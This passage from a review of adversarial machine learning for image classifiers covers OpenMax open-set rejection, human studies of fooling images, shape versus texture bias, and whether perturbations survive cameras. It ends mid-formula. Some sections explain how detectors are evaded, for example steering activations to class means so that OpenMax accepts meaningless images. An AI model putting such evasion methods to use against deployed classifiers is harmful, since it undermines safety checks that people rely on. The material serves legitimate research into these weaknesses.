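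OpenMax was much better at rejecting fooling images than photographs of unknown classes. Some unknown classes are very close to known ones. Softmax labelled a photograph of a subway train, which has no class in the 2012 list, "streetcar" with 52% confidence, and OpenMax raised this to 64%. OpenMax also wrongly rejected a photograph of a mushroom that AlexNet had correctly labelled with 99.9% confidence.

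Some rejections of ordinary photographs were reasonable. One photograph officially labelled as a lizard also showed a jeep. OpenMax rejected the whole picture as a poor match for the lizard class, but accepted separate crops of the lizard and the jeep under their own labels. Bendale and Boult noticed that OpenMax often rejected photographs that AlexNet had mislabelled, especially those with several objects.

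### What the theorem limits

Bendale and Boult also prove that a network with OpenMax meets the formal definition of open set recognition. The outlier probability rises steadily as an activation vector moves away from a class mean, so the class's weight falls. (In the printed proof 1 − *ω* falls, but with the weight used in the code, *ω* falls.) Far enough from every mean, most of the score moves to "unknown". Each class therefore covers only a limited region around its mean, whereas under the softmax its region can extend without limit.

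OpenMax eventually rejects images along the rays that Hein and colleagues studied, because scaling up an image moves its activation vector ever farther from the class means.

The theorem concerns distance between activation vectors, not between pictures. AlexNet reduces more than 150,000 colour values to 1,000 scores, so many different pictures must have nearly the same activation vector. If the activation vector for a picture of static matches the mean for "goldfish", OpenMax treats the picture as a typical goldfish. The theorem does not limit how many such pictures exist or how little they look like fish.

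Bendale and Boult chose activation space because adversarial examples are very close to photographs in pixel space. A limit on pixel distance would accept them, but a later layer might distinguish them from photographs. In the one example they give, AlexNet classified a hammerhead photograph with invisible changes as "scuba diver", and OpenMax rejected it because the scores did not fit that class. After a slight blur, OpenMax accepted the picture as a hammerhead with a probability of 79%.

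The main OpenMax experiment excluded adversarial examples because the result would depend on the choice of class pairs. Most randomly chosen pairs are as unrelated as sharks and divers, and OpenMax would probably reject those images. The method fails when the target is closely related to the original class, such as a great white shark for a hammerhead, because the two patterns are too similar, and an attacker who is free to choose the target can exploit this.

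Yoshihashi and colleagues see a more basic weakness in the activation vector. Training encourages it to separate the known classes, but not to preserve other information that may distinguish an unfamiliar image. They trained networks to reconstruct the input as well as classify it, and measured distance using both the class scores and a compressed description of the image. Their method outperformed earlier ones, including OpenMax, for most combinations of known and unknown data, without making the network noticeably worse at ordinary classification.

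In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017), Ge, Demyanov and colleagues tried to model the unknown class explicitly by training on synthetic examples of it. Yoshihashi and colleagues report that this worked for handwritten characters but not for natural images, which were too hard to generate at the time.

### Images made to pass OpenMax

The fooling images that Bendale and Boult tested were made to fool a softmax, using a search that did not penalise odd patterns of scores. They expected OpenMax to be much harder to fool, because an image would also need suitable scores for the other 999 classes. They hoped that any image with such scores would also look right to people.

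Two years later Boult helped to show that this hope was mistaken. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, attacked OpenMax on GoogLeNet by steering an image's activation vector towards a chosen target *t*. If *f*(*x*) is the activation vector of image *x*, their method follows the gradient that reduces

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\| t - f(x) \|^2$$

They tried two kinds of target. One was an artificial vector with a score of 100 for the chosen class and −100 for every other class, the natural choice for fooling a softmax. The other was the chosen class's mean activation vector, which OpenMax treats as the most typical point.

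They started from eight photographs, two of Nguyen and colleagues' patterned fooling images and two images of random noise. OpenMax initially rejected all four of the unrecognisable images. For each starting image, Rozsa and colleagues tried to reach every other ImageNet class within 500 steps. Averaged over the images in each group, the success rates were:

| Final layer and target | From photographs | From unrecognisable images |
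|---|---|---|
| Softmax, artificial scores | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Softmax, class mean | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| OpenMax, artificial scores | 81.2% | 77.3% |
| OpenMax, class mean | 99.5% | 95.9% |

OpenMax gave some protection against the artificial target, which lies far from the mean of any class. The attack's success rate fell to 64.5% for one photograph, of a marmot. But when the attack targeted the class means, OpenMax was as easy to fool as the softmax. The changes to the photographs were too small to notice, so an image can reproduce a class's whole pattern of scores without looking any more like that class.

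The attack stopped as soon as the label changed, regardless of confidence. A stingray photograph that OpenMax labelled correctly with 92.2% confidence became a "goldfish" with 28.9%, so a strict threshold would have rejected it. The experiment shows that OpenMax accepts meaningless images under a chosen label, but not that it does so with near certainty. A longer search might have raised the confidence, since each step moves the image closer to the point where the outlier probability is lowest.

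The attacker also needs the network's gradients and the class means. Rozsa and colleagues expected that an attacker without the means could do about as well by averaging the activation vectors of a few correctly labelled photographs.

### Ordinary classifiers as detectors

OpenMax's advantage over a plain threshold also depends on how good the underlying network is. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared networks' accuracy on known classes with their ability to tell known classes from unknown ones. It measured that ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image of a known class scores higher than a randomly chosen image of an unknown class. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

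The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 across the standard small datasets. On ImageNet, with a wide range of network designs, it was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was almost perfect.

This suggested that training a classifier better would also make it better at detecting unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues trained for longer, varied the training images more, and used label smoothing, which sets the training target below 100% confidence. They also replaced softmax confidence with the highest raw score, because unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker responses overall and the softmax discards most of that information. The table gives the AUROC on TinyImageNet with 20 known and 180 unknown classes. ARPL + CS, one of the best specialised methods at the time, learns points that represent "not this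 class" and trains on generated images that are hard to classify.

| Detector | As first reported | With improved training |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.7% | 82.7% |
| Highest raw score | none | 83.0% |
| ARPL + CS | 78.2% | 82.5% |

Over six datasets, the average difference between the highest raw score and the retrained ARPL + CS was only 0.03 points. Much of the apparent progress in open set recognition may therefore have come from better training rather than new ways to reject images. Bendale and Boult's comparison was fair in this respect because OpenMax and the softmax used the same AlexNet. But that network labelled only 57.1% of validation photographs correctly, and a better one might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

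Even good classifiers struggle to reject unknown classes that resemble the known ones. On ImageNet, using the highest raw score to detect unknown classes gave an AUROC of 78.7% for dissimilar classes and 72.8% for similar ones. The number of unknown classes mattered far less than their similarity, since going from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points.

These figures are for photographs of real objects. The highest raw score is a poor defence against fooling images because Simonyan and colleagues' gradient search maximises that score. Anyone who can run the search can make an image that the detector accepts.

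Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, retested OpenMax on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a much stronger network than AlexNet. They compared five detectors, applying each to networks trained in three ways. The first used only images of the known classes. The second added a class for "negative" images, meaning photographs of classes that the network should reject. The third trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the known classes when given a negative image, which is the output that Goodfellow and colleagues had said a rubbish image should get.

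Training for an even spread helped almost every detector, and OpenMax was one of the two that gained most from a better-trained network. This is expected, because a detector added afterwards can't separate known and unknown images if the network has already given them the same features. But most of the methods worked well only on the negative classes from training and tended to do poorly on classes the network had never seen, especially in the harder tests. Nguyen and colleagues' extra class may have the same weakness.

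### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Most leading detectors still leave the network unchanged and compute a score from its last layers. Some describe each class's features with a bell curve instead of fitting a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, argue that these methods discard useful information. Before its final layer, a typical convolutional network averages each filter's responses over the image, so a filter that responds strongly in one corner can have the same average as one that responds weakly everywhere. Catalyst computes statistics of the responses before they are averaged, such as their maximum and spread, and uses them to scale an existing detector's score up or down.

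OpenMax is also still in use, including outside image recognition. *C2T-OpenMax* (2026) adapts it to recognise individual devices from their WiFi signals and reject unknown ones. It sets the rejection threshold using only known devices, which avoids tuning the detector to a particular sample of unknown devices.

A detector that does better on unfamiliar photographs may still fail on images made to pass it. Most of these scores are smooth functions of the network's responses, so someone with access to the network can add the score to the search and follow its gradient, as Rozsa and colleagues did with the distance to the class mean. Catalyst's extra statistics give an attacker more to match, but the attacker can compute them too. Only running the search would show how much harder they make it.

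The images that Gupta, Adami and Dolson's searches found in 2025 usually still got past a last layer retrained to reject fooling images. The nearly blank images that Gupta, Pandya and colleagues made for DINOv3 in 2026 are closer to the attack on OpenMax. They matched the average features of their class almost as closely as real photographs did, so a detector that relied only on that similarity would have accepted many of them. The search that produced these nearly blank images did not need the network's gradients.

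## What people see in images that fool networks

Nguyen and colleagues called some of their evolved images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". A network may confidently label such an image "starfish", but this alone doesn't show that it sees very differently from a person, because people and networks are usually given different tasks. AlexNet has to pick one of 1,000 labels, whereas a person can say that the picture shows orange and blue shapes and nothing in particular. A fair comparison has to give people the same kind of choice.

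### Guessing the network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight online experiments of this kind, most with about 200 people each. In all but one, they told people that a machine had labelled some pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to work out which labels it had chosen.

The first experiment used 48 CPPN images that fool AlexNet. Each image appeared with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the labels of the other 47 images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to prefer the random label for only three images.

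Colour alone might explain this result, since people would call an orange-yellow blob a bagel before a pinwheel. In the second experiment, people therefore chose between AlexNet's top two labels for each image, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Agreement with AlexNet was lower but still above chance. In the next two experiments, people saw all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, while the other was asked "What is this?" The results were nearly identical, so people did not need to reason about how a machine might behave in order to agree with it.

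For the images that look like television static, Zhou and Firestone reversed the task. People saw a label, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and chose the best match from eight static images. They matched each of the eight images to its label more often than chance, and they improved with practice. However, the images may not be pure static, as some seem to contain a small object near the centre when examined closely.

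The last three experiments used visibly altered pictures of real things: handwritten digits, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could do the same with changes spread too thinly to see.

They reported mean agreement for the first experiment only. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated it for the other experiments from the public data.

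| Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN | Network's label among 48 | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN | "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | One of eight images to match a label | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
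| Altered digits | One of the nine other digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

### How 88% and 10% describe the same answers

When people chose from 48 labels, 88% scored above chance, but the average person matched AlexNet on fewer than five of the 48 images. Both figures can be true because someone who guesses every time matches one image on average, so two matches are enough to count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who matched exactly one image as above chance.

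Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would pass this test. If everyone had a 10% chance of matching AlexNet on each image, about 98% would pass. The percentage of people above chance therefore shows that the effect is widespread, but is a poor measure of its size. Of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments, none matched AlexNet on even half of the images.

Agreement varied widely across images. Most people could identify the chain-link fence, which looks like one, and the computer keyboard image has the right repeating rectangles. In the first 48-label experiment, AlexNet's label was the most popular answer for a quarter of the images. On average it ranked ninth in popularity, compared with the rank of 24 or 25 expected from guessing.

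Dujmović and colleagues reported that agreement was "at or below chance" for 21 of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone found only about ten images for which agreement was not above chance at all, so the count of 21 apparently includes images for which it was above chance but not statistically significant.

### Labels that fit the picture equally well

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple features to rule out unlikely labels. One image, which AlexNet classifies as a volcano, contains a glowing orange curve. That is enough to choose "volcano" over "penguin", but the curve could also fit "table lamp" or "lighter".

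The researchers showed people ten of the 48 images, each with AlexNet's label and three alternatives. When they picked the alternatives at random from the original 48 labels, people agreed with AlexNet 49.8% of the time. When they instead picked alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. For the volcano image, these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

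The second experiment tested whether people and AlexNet at least share an idea of certain classes. Nguyen and colleagues had published five images for each class. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class, then showed the chosen images to two new groups with random alternative labels. Agreement with the network's label was well above the 25% expected by chance for the best images and significantly below it for the worst, though the network was equally confident about both. People may therefore recognise one image that AlexNet labels a penguin and actively reject another.

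Their third experiment compared four kinds of evolved image, and people chose from ten labels each time, so guessing would give 10% agreement with the network. Agreement averaged 26% for images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet. For MNIST, it was 13.5% with the CPPN encoding and 10.4% with the direct encoding. Even the 13.5% may be partly due to people answering "0" or "1" more often than the other digits.

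In the fourth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made new static images by starting with random pixels and following the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified them as the target class with more than 99% confidence. People saw three of these images alongside photographs of the target class and picked the one that matched. They did no better than chance overall, and no single image scored significantly above chance. So Zhou and Firestone's above-chance result for static depended on their particular images, which came from an evolutionary search.

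AlexNet and GoogLeNet usually disagreed on images evolved for just one of them. When networks disagree with each other on an image, low agreement between people and a network means less, because nobody would expect people to respond to details that work on only one network.

In their fifth experiment, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images from 10,000 evolved ones, choosing only images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. People still picked the networks' label well above chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives were competitive. Images that fool many networks were thus no easier for people to match to the networks' labels.

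Some choices in this experiment made people less likely to agree with the networks. The researchers removed any image that they thought clearly depicted its class, and they based the competing labels on what 20 other people had said the images looked like. However, these labels were also available to the networks, which almost unanimously gave a different one.

### Firestone's reply

The journal published its reviews of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues alongside their responses. Firestone was one of the reviewers, and the longest set of comments is evidently his, as it mentions a message that Nguyen sent "to us" about Zhou and Firestone's 2019 paper. According to these comments, Zhou and Firestone had only set out to show that the images were not "totally unrecognizable".

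The reviewer compares this to testing a claim that a diet is totally ineffective. One could measure the average weight loss or count how many people lost any weight. If 95% of dieters lose weight, the claim is false even if most lose very little. By this standard, the new analysis supports Zhou and Firestone, since mean agreement was above chance in all eight of their experiments.

The reviewer also objected that the competitive labels were a form of "double-dipping", because the researchers chose labels that looked right to them and then found that other people agreed. As for the best and worst images, Zhou and Firestone had already predicted that a search would produce some images that people can decipher and some that they can't.

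Dujmović and colleagues accepted some of this. They dropped the phrase "statistically unsound" from their paper, and held the vote on the best and worst images after reviewers questioned the team's own selection. An early version had the blunter title *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (2019). But they replied that Zhou and Firestone had claimed more than the reviewer admitted, including "surprisingly universal agreement" and an ability to appreciate "deeper features". They also pointed out that Nguyen and colleagues had only said that unrecognisable images were possible, and had noted that some images make sense once the label is known.

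Much of the dispute is therefore about how to describe a result that both sides accept. Many CPPN images look more like the network's label than like a random one, but few resemble it closely enough to rule out similar-looking things. Dujmović and colleagues have the better evidence on whether people and networks share "deeper features". Zhou and Firestone relied on the comparison with AlexNet's second choice, but people may find a different alternative more tempting. When the alternatives shared the obvious colours and curves, most of the agreement between people and the network disappeared.

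### Are people and networks doing the same task?

Even if people and AlexNet always chose the same labels, that would not mean people think the images show those objects. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. A person can explain that difference, but AlexNet can only give the closest label it has.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone develops this into a general argument. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does in a particular test. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They may drop toys because they have poor motor control, so a fair test of their knowledge must not depend on it.

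Firestone suggests several ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair to both. Researchers can restrict people to the machine's labels, give the machine blurred vision like a human eye's, or adapt the task to each. Lepori and Firestone recommend similar "sensitive tests" for speech that machines understand but that other researchers had described as unintelligible to people.

A fair test can also confirm that a difference between people and networks is real. Firestone's example is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Both people and networks have only two possible answers, and the shapes are easy to see. On one such problem, people learned the rule from six examples, while the best of nine convolutional networks was still not significantly above chance after a million.

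The limited choice of labels can explain why a network calls an orange curve a volcano, but it can't explain the results of Dujmović and colleagues' fourth experiment, which used static generated with gradients. People had a limited choice of labels there too and still performed at chance. The reviewer agreed that this result "really does show chance-level classification". His remaining explanation was that the static may contain patterns too fine for the eye to pick out.

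Dujmović and colleagues doubt that acuity is the main explanation for fooling images in general. The same search produces some images that people can decipher and others that they can't, and there is no reason to think that only the second group depends on detail people can't see. Networks also make mistakes when only an object's colours or pose change, and people can see those changes perfectly well. This argument is strong for the CPPN images, which have large shapes, but weaker for static. Testing the acuity explanation would require images made for networks limited to the detail that people can see.

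### Perturbations that mislead people at a glance

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, had already tried this with photographs, altering each one to fool ten convolutional networks at once. Every network had an extra first layer that blurred the image as a human eye would, leaving the edges less sharp than the centre. This layer would remove perturbations that depended on details the eye can't resolve.

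The altered pictures showed cats or dogs, spiders or snakes, and broccoli or cabbage. Each colour value changed by 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is noticeable but doesn't hide the object. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of black and white noise to interrupt processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

Any added noise might cause mistakes by making a picture harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same perturbations turned upside down, which kept their strength but changed how they lined up with the picture. People made more mistakes with the original perturbations than with the inverted ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes.

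In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. A session on cats and dogs, for instance, might include an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the targeted class significantly more often than 50% of the time. The perturbation therefore pushed them towards a particular class, which loss of image quality alone would not do.

Elsayed and colleagues did not find that these pictures generally fool people who have time to look. One possible reason is that feedback between brain areas corrects the first impression, and a brief display prevents this. Another is that other images can fool people even when they have plenty of time, but networks without such feedback are poor tools for finding them.

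The effect on people was modest. The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) has the same groups of participants, so it apparently uses the same data. The perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with inverted ones (95% confidence interval). Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by how much the scores typically vary, was 0.66. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

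People may make some of their extra mistakes on adversarial pictures simply because a perturbation happens to cover an important part of the animal. In a study by Veerabadran and colleagues, people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

### Small perturbations and unhurried choices

To avoid this problem, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller changes and no time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. Both copies show the same object, so the object can't determine the answer.

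One experiment made two copies of a picture and perturbed one towards the picture's own class and the other away from it. People then had to choose, for example, the more cat-like of two cats. But a perturbation could make a cat look more or less cat-like just by sharpening or blurring it, so the next experiment perturbed one copy towards a different class and added a mirror image of the same perturbation to the other. This matched the strength of the changes, though not necessarily how visible they were.

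The last of the three gives the best control. For example, one copy of a photograph was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In alternating blocks of trials, people chose the copy that looked more like a cat or the one that looked more like a truck, and their choices changed with the question. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't produce this pattern. But the question makes little sense when the photograph shows an omelette, and people may interpret it in different ways.

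Each experiment had nearly 400 participants and used changes of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to each colour value. Averaged over these sizes, people chose the same copy as the networks 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two. Larger changes had a larger effect, but even a change of 2, less than 1% of the range, had a reliable effect in all three experiments, with Cohen's *d* of about 0.2.

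In the cat-or-truck experiment, people chose the intended answer 52% of the time when the change was 2. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Lapses of attention pull people's scores towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues do not think this accounts for most of the gap. When people had to name what was in an altered picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16.

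These results rule out the idea that a perturbation means nothing to people. They fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which perturbations contain faint patterns that actually predict the label. People seem to be slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns but normally pay far more attention to the visible object, whereas the network is influenced far more by the patterns.

The kind of network also matters. Veerabadran and colleagues perturbed one copy of an image using a convolutional network and another using a vision transformer, pushing both towards the same class. People clearly preferred the transformer's version (*d* = 0.91). Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and the transformer relied slightly more on shape than the convolutional network did.

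### Texture, shape and the size of features

The importance of edges and shape is relevant to Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that networks rely more on small and medium-sized features than on global structure. If they are right, networks should also neglect the overall shape of ordinary objects.

Baker and colleagues (2018) and Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested networks on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's shape covered in elephant skin. According to Firestone, many networks answered "elephant", but people were not misled. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that people choose the shape about 95% of the time in this test, while a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture on 70–80% of trials.

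This preference for texture is not built into convolutional networks. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in random styles, so that cats no longer shared a texture and could be recognized only by their shape. Networks trained on these pictures began to answer "cat". Firestone takes this as another case where networks performed differently from people without lacking the ability in question, because they could use shape once their training required it.

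The test has several flaws. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline. It also fills the background, so the network receives far more texture than shape. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

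Later measurements support these criticisms. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) asked people to identify the shape and the texture in such images and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so the supposedly correct texture was often unclear. When *Visual Anagrams* removed the texture from the background, ordinary networks' shape scores rose by as much as training on repainted pictures raises them. The networks hadn't changed, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a network recognizes shape better.

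Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict between clues by weakening one kind of information at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of words. To disrupt shape, the researchers cut a picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the whole object but leaves many parts intact, while a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the parts too. To weaken texture, the researchers used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges.

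| Change to the photographs | Accuracy retained by a standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled in a 3 by 3 grid | 83% |
| Texture smoothed | 80% |
| Shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid | 28% |

People retained 76% of their accuracy with the 6 by 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape rather than texture.

The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. Removing more of the texture might have done more damage. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* built a cleaner set of test images, on which convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised 63% of the textures and 46% of the shapes.

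Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion depends more on the size of a feature than on whether it counts as texture or shape. A ResNet-50 that still classifies most images correctly after they are cut into nine pieces and shuffled can't depend much on global structure. This fits the CPPN images well, since red stitching and rows of buttons are also local features.

But people also coped better with the 3 by 3 grid than with the 6 by 6 one. People can therefore also recognise an object without its global structure, at least when they have only 16 categories to choose from. People and the network differed more clearly when the parts were broken up as well, with people keeping 76% of their accuracy and the network 28%.

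### Shape in newer networks

That gap has narrowed with better training. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained by modern methods retained 62% of its accuracy with the 6 by 6 grid, while the network that retained 28% had the same design. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, retained 65%. Other modern designs, including EfficientNet and MobileNet variants, still depended heavily on local shape. Models trained on both images and text came closest to people overall.

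*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports a benefit from language guidance, which made networks rely markedly more on shape when tested on a version of TinyImageNet with conflicting shapes and textures. Standard networks still relied mostly on texture.

Imitating how human vision develops produced a larger change. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained a ResNet-50 this way and measured its shape bias, the share of decisions that follow shape when shape and texture conflict. One version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Another reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. Children aged four to six average 0.88.

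The developmental networks had a stronger shape bias than any other current model in the comparison, including vision transformers and large models trained on images and text. But these scores come from the conflict test, so they share its problems with background texture. They also measure whether a network favours shape or texture when the two conflict, and a network could favour shape by recognising a cat's ears without using how they fit together with the rest of the cat.

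## Whether the failures survive cameras and changing viewpoints

In most of the attacks described so far, the network received the misleading image as a file, with every pixel exactly as the search had left it. A cheque reader or a car gets its images from a scanner or camera, which shifts, blurs and recolours what it captures. If these changes restore the right label, adversarial examples matter much less outside the laboratory.

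### The case that cameras undo the damage

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, simulated the effect of scanning on adversarial digits. They printed an image, scanned it back in, and chose a few small changes that imitate the result. They applied these changes to 10,000 MNIST test digits and to two sets of 10,000 adversarial examples. One set came from the fast gradient sign method, and the other from a variant that follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Before the changes, their LeNet had mislabelled every adversarial example. The table shows its accuracy afterwards.

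| Change to the image | Ordinary digits | Gradient sign examples | Gradient value examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Shift by one pixel | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Added noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
| Slight blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| Crop to 27 by 27 pixels and enlarge | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four together | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
| Five crops, with predictions added up | 98.67% | 90.94% | 81.66% |
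| Binarisation | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

Binarisation, a common first step in reading text, turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This barely alters an MNIST digit but removes a faint grey smudge. If the threshold is halfway between black and white, a perturbation survives only if it changes a pixel by about half the range, which people would see as a spot of ink or a gap in a stroke. Graese and colleagues called adversarial examples "an academic curiosity, not a security threat" for text recognition. They excluded cases in which someone submits the image file directly, because no scanner would then disturb it.

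The other rows are less impressive than they look because the gradient sign examples were made by raising *ε* only until the label changed. Each example had barely crossed the decision boundary, so a small disturbance could push it back. Larger perturbations might well have survived more often. Photographs also have no equivalent of binarisation. In a first test on ImageNet, Graese and colleagues applied the four combined changes to 15,000 adversarial photographs, and GoogLeNet's top label was then correct for 63%.

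They also argued that driverless cars benefit from photographing a sign many times as they approach it. They calculated that if each frame has an independent 10% chance of being misread, the chance of 15 errors in 30 frames is about one in a million. (Their formula gives about one in six million.) But frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same view, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 30 frames were read correctly or misread together, the chance of a wrong majority would be 10%.

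In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) used moving cameras to test YOLO, a detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as name them. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs by each of three methods, allowing changes as large as 51 out of 255 for the gradient sign method, and printed the results on A4 paper. From half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% to 57% of the altered ones, depending on the method. From 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% to 33% of the altered ones.

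Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO called one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. The other altered signs did no worse than unaltered prints. They concluded that a car could ignore the occasional mistake by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

These results are weaker evidence about the effect of distance than they seem. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. The researchers also tested YOLO on a second set of signs, altered to fool a traffic sign classifier. Those made with the gradient sign method became more effective with distance, probably because perturbations made for the classifier were coarser. They cut YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from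 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues also admitted that their attack on YOLO was inefficient because it targeted some outputs unrelated to stop signs.

They also asked, more broadly, whether anyone could make an image that stays adversarial from most viewpoints. If not, they thought, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Photographs of printed pages

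Some adversarial examples still fool a network when seen through a camera, without any special preparation. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and classified the photos with Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that the network labels correctly after printing and photographing. The table gives this rate for tests of 102 randomly chosen photographs each.

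| Method | Largest change 2 | Largest change 4 | Largest change 8 | Largest change 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| Repeated small steps | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Adversarial images made in a single step, the crudest method, survived being photographed best. With pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255, the network correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographs of these images, compared with 79.8% of the photographs of the originals. Methods that repeat the step find finer patterns, which are more effective when the network reads the image from a file but easier for a camera to destroy.

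High confidence before printing did not guarantee that an adversarial image would still fool the network once photographed. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test using only images that the network had mislabelled with at least 80% confidence. For the least-likely-class method at the largest perturbation size, the destruction rate (the share of adversarial images that no longer fooled the network after being photographed) rose from 72.2% to 87.5%. They suspect that the method reaches such high confidence through delicate combinations of pixel values that a photograph does not preserve.

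"Adversarial examples in the physical world" applied simple digital changes to 1,000 images to find out which parts of printing and photographing undo adversarial perturbations. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the examples made by the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression were much more destructive, undoing up to 80–90% of the examples made by iterative methods.

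The experiment by Kurakin and colleagues answers the claim that photographing an adversarial image is enough to remove the threat, but not the objection about viewpoint. They held the phone roughly straight in front of each printed page, under ordinary indoor lighting, and a program used square codes in the page's corners to straighten and crop every picture. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), judged that their printed images seemed to work only in limited settings like these.

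### Optimising over many views at once

All these perturbations came from searches that looked at one exact image. Nothing in the loss rewarded a pattern for surviving rotation or blur, so it's unsurprising that many did not. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the changes into the search itself. They call the method expectation over transformation. If *T* is a range of random transformations, such as rotations, changes of distance and changes of lighting, the search looks for the image *x*′ that solves

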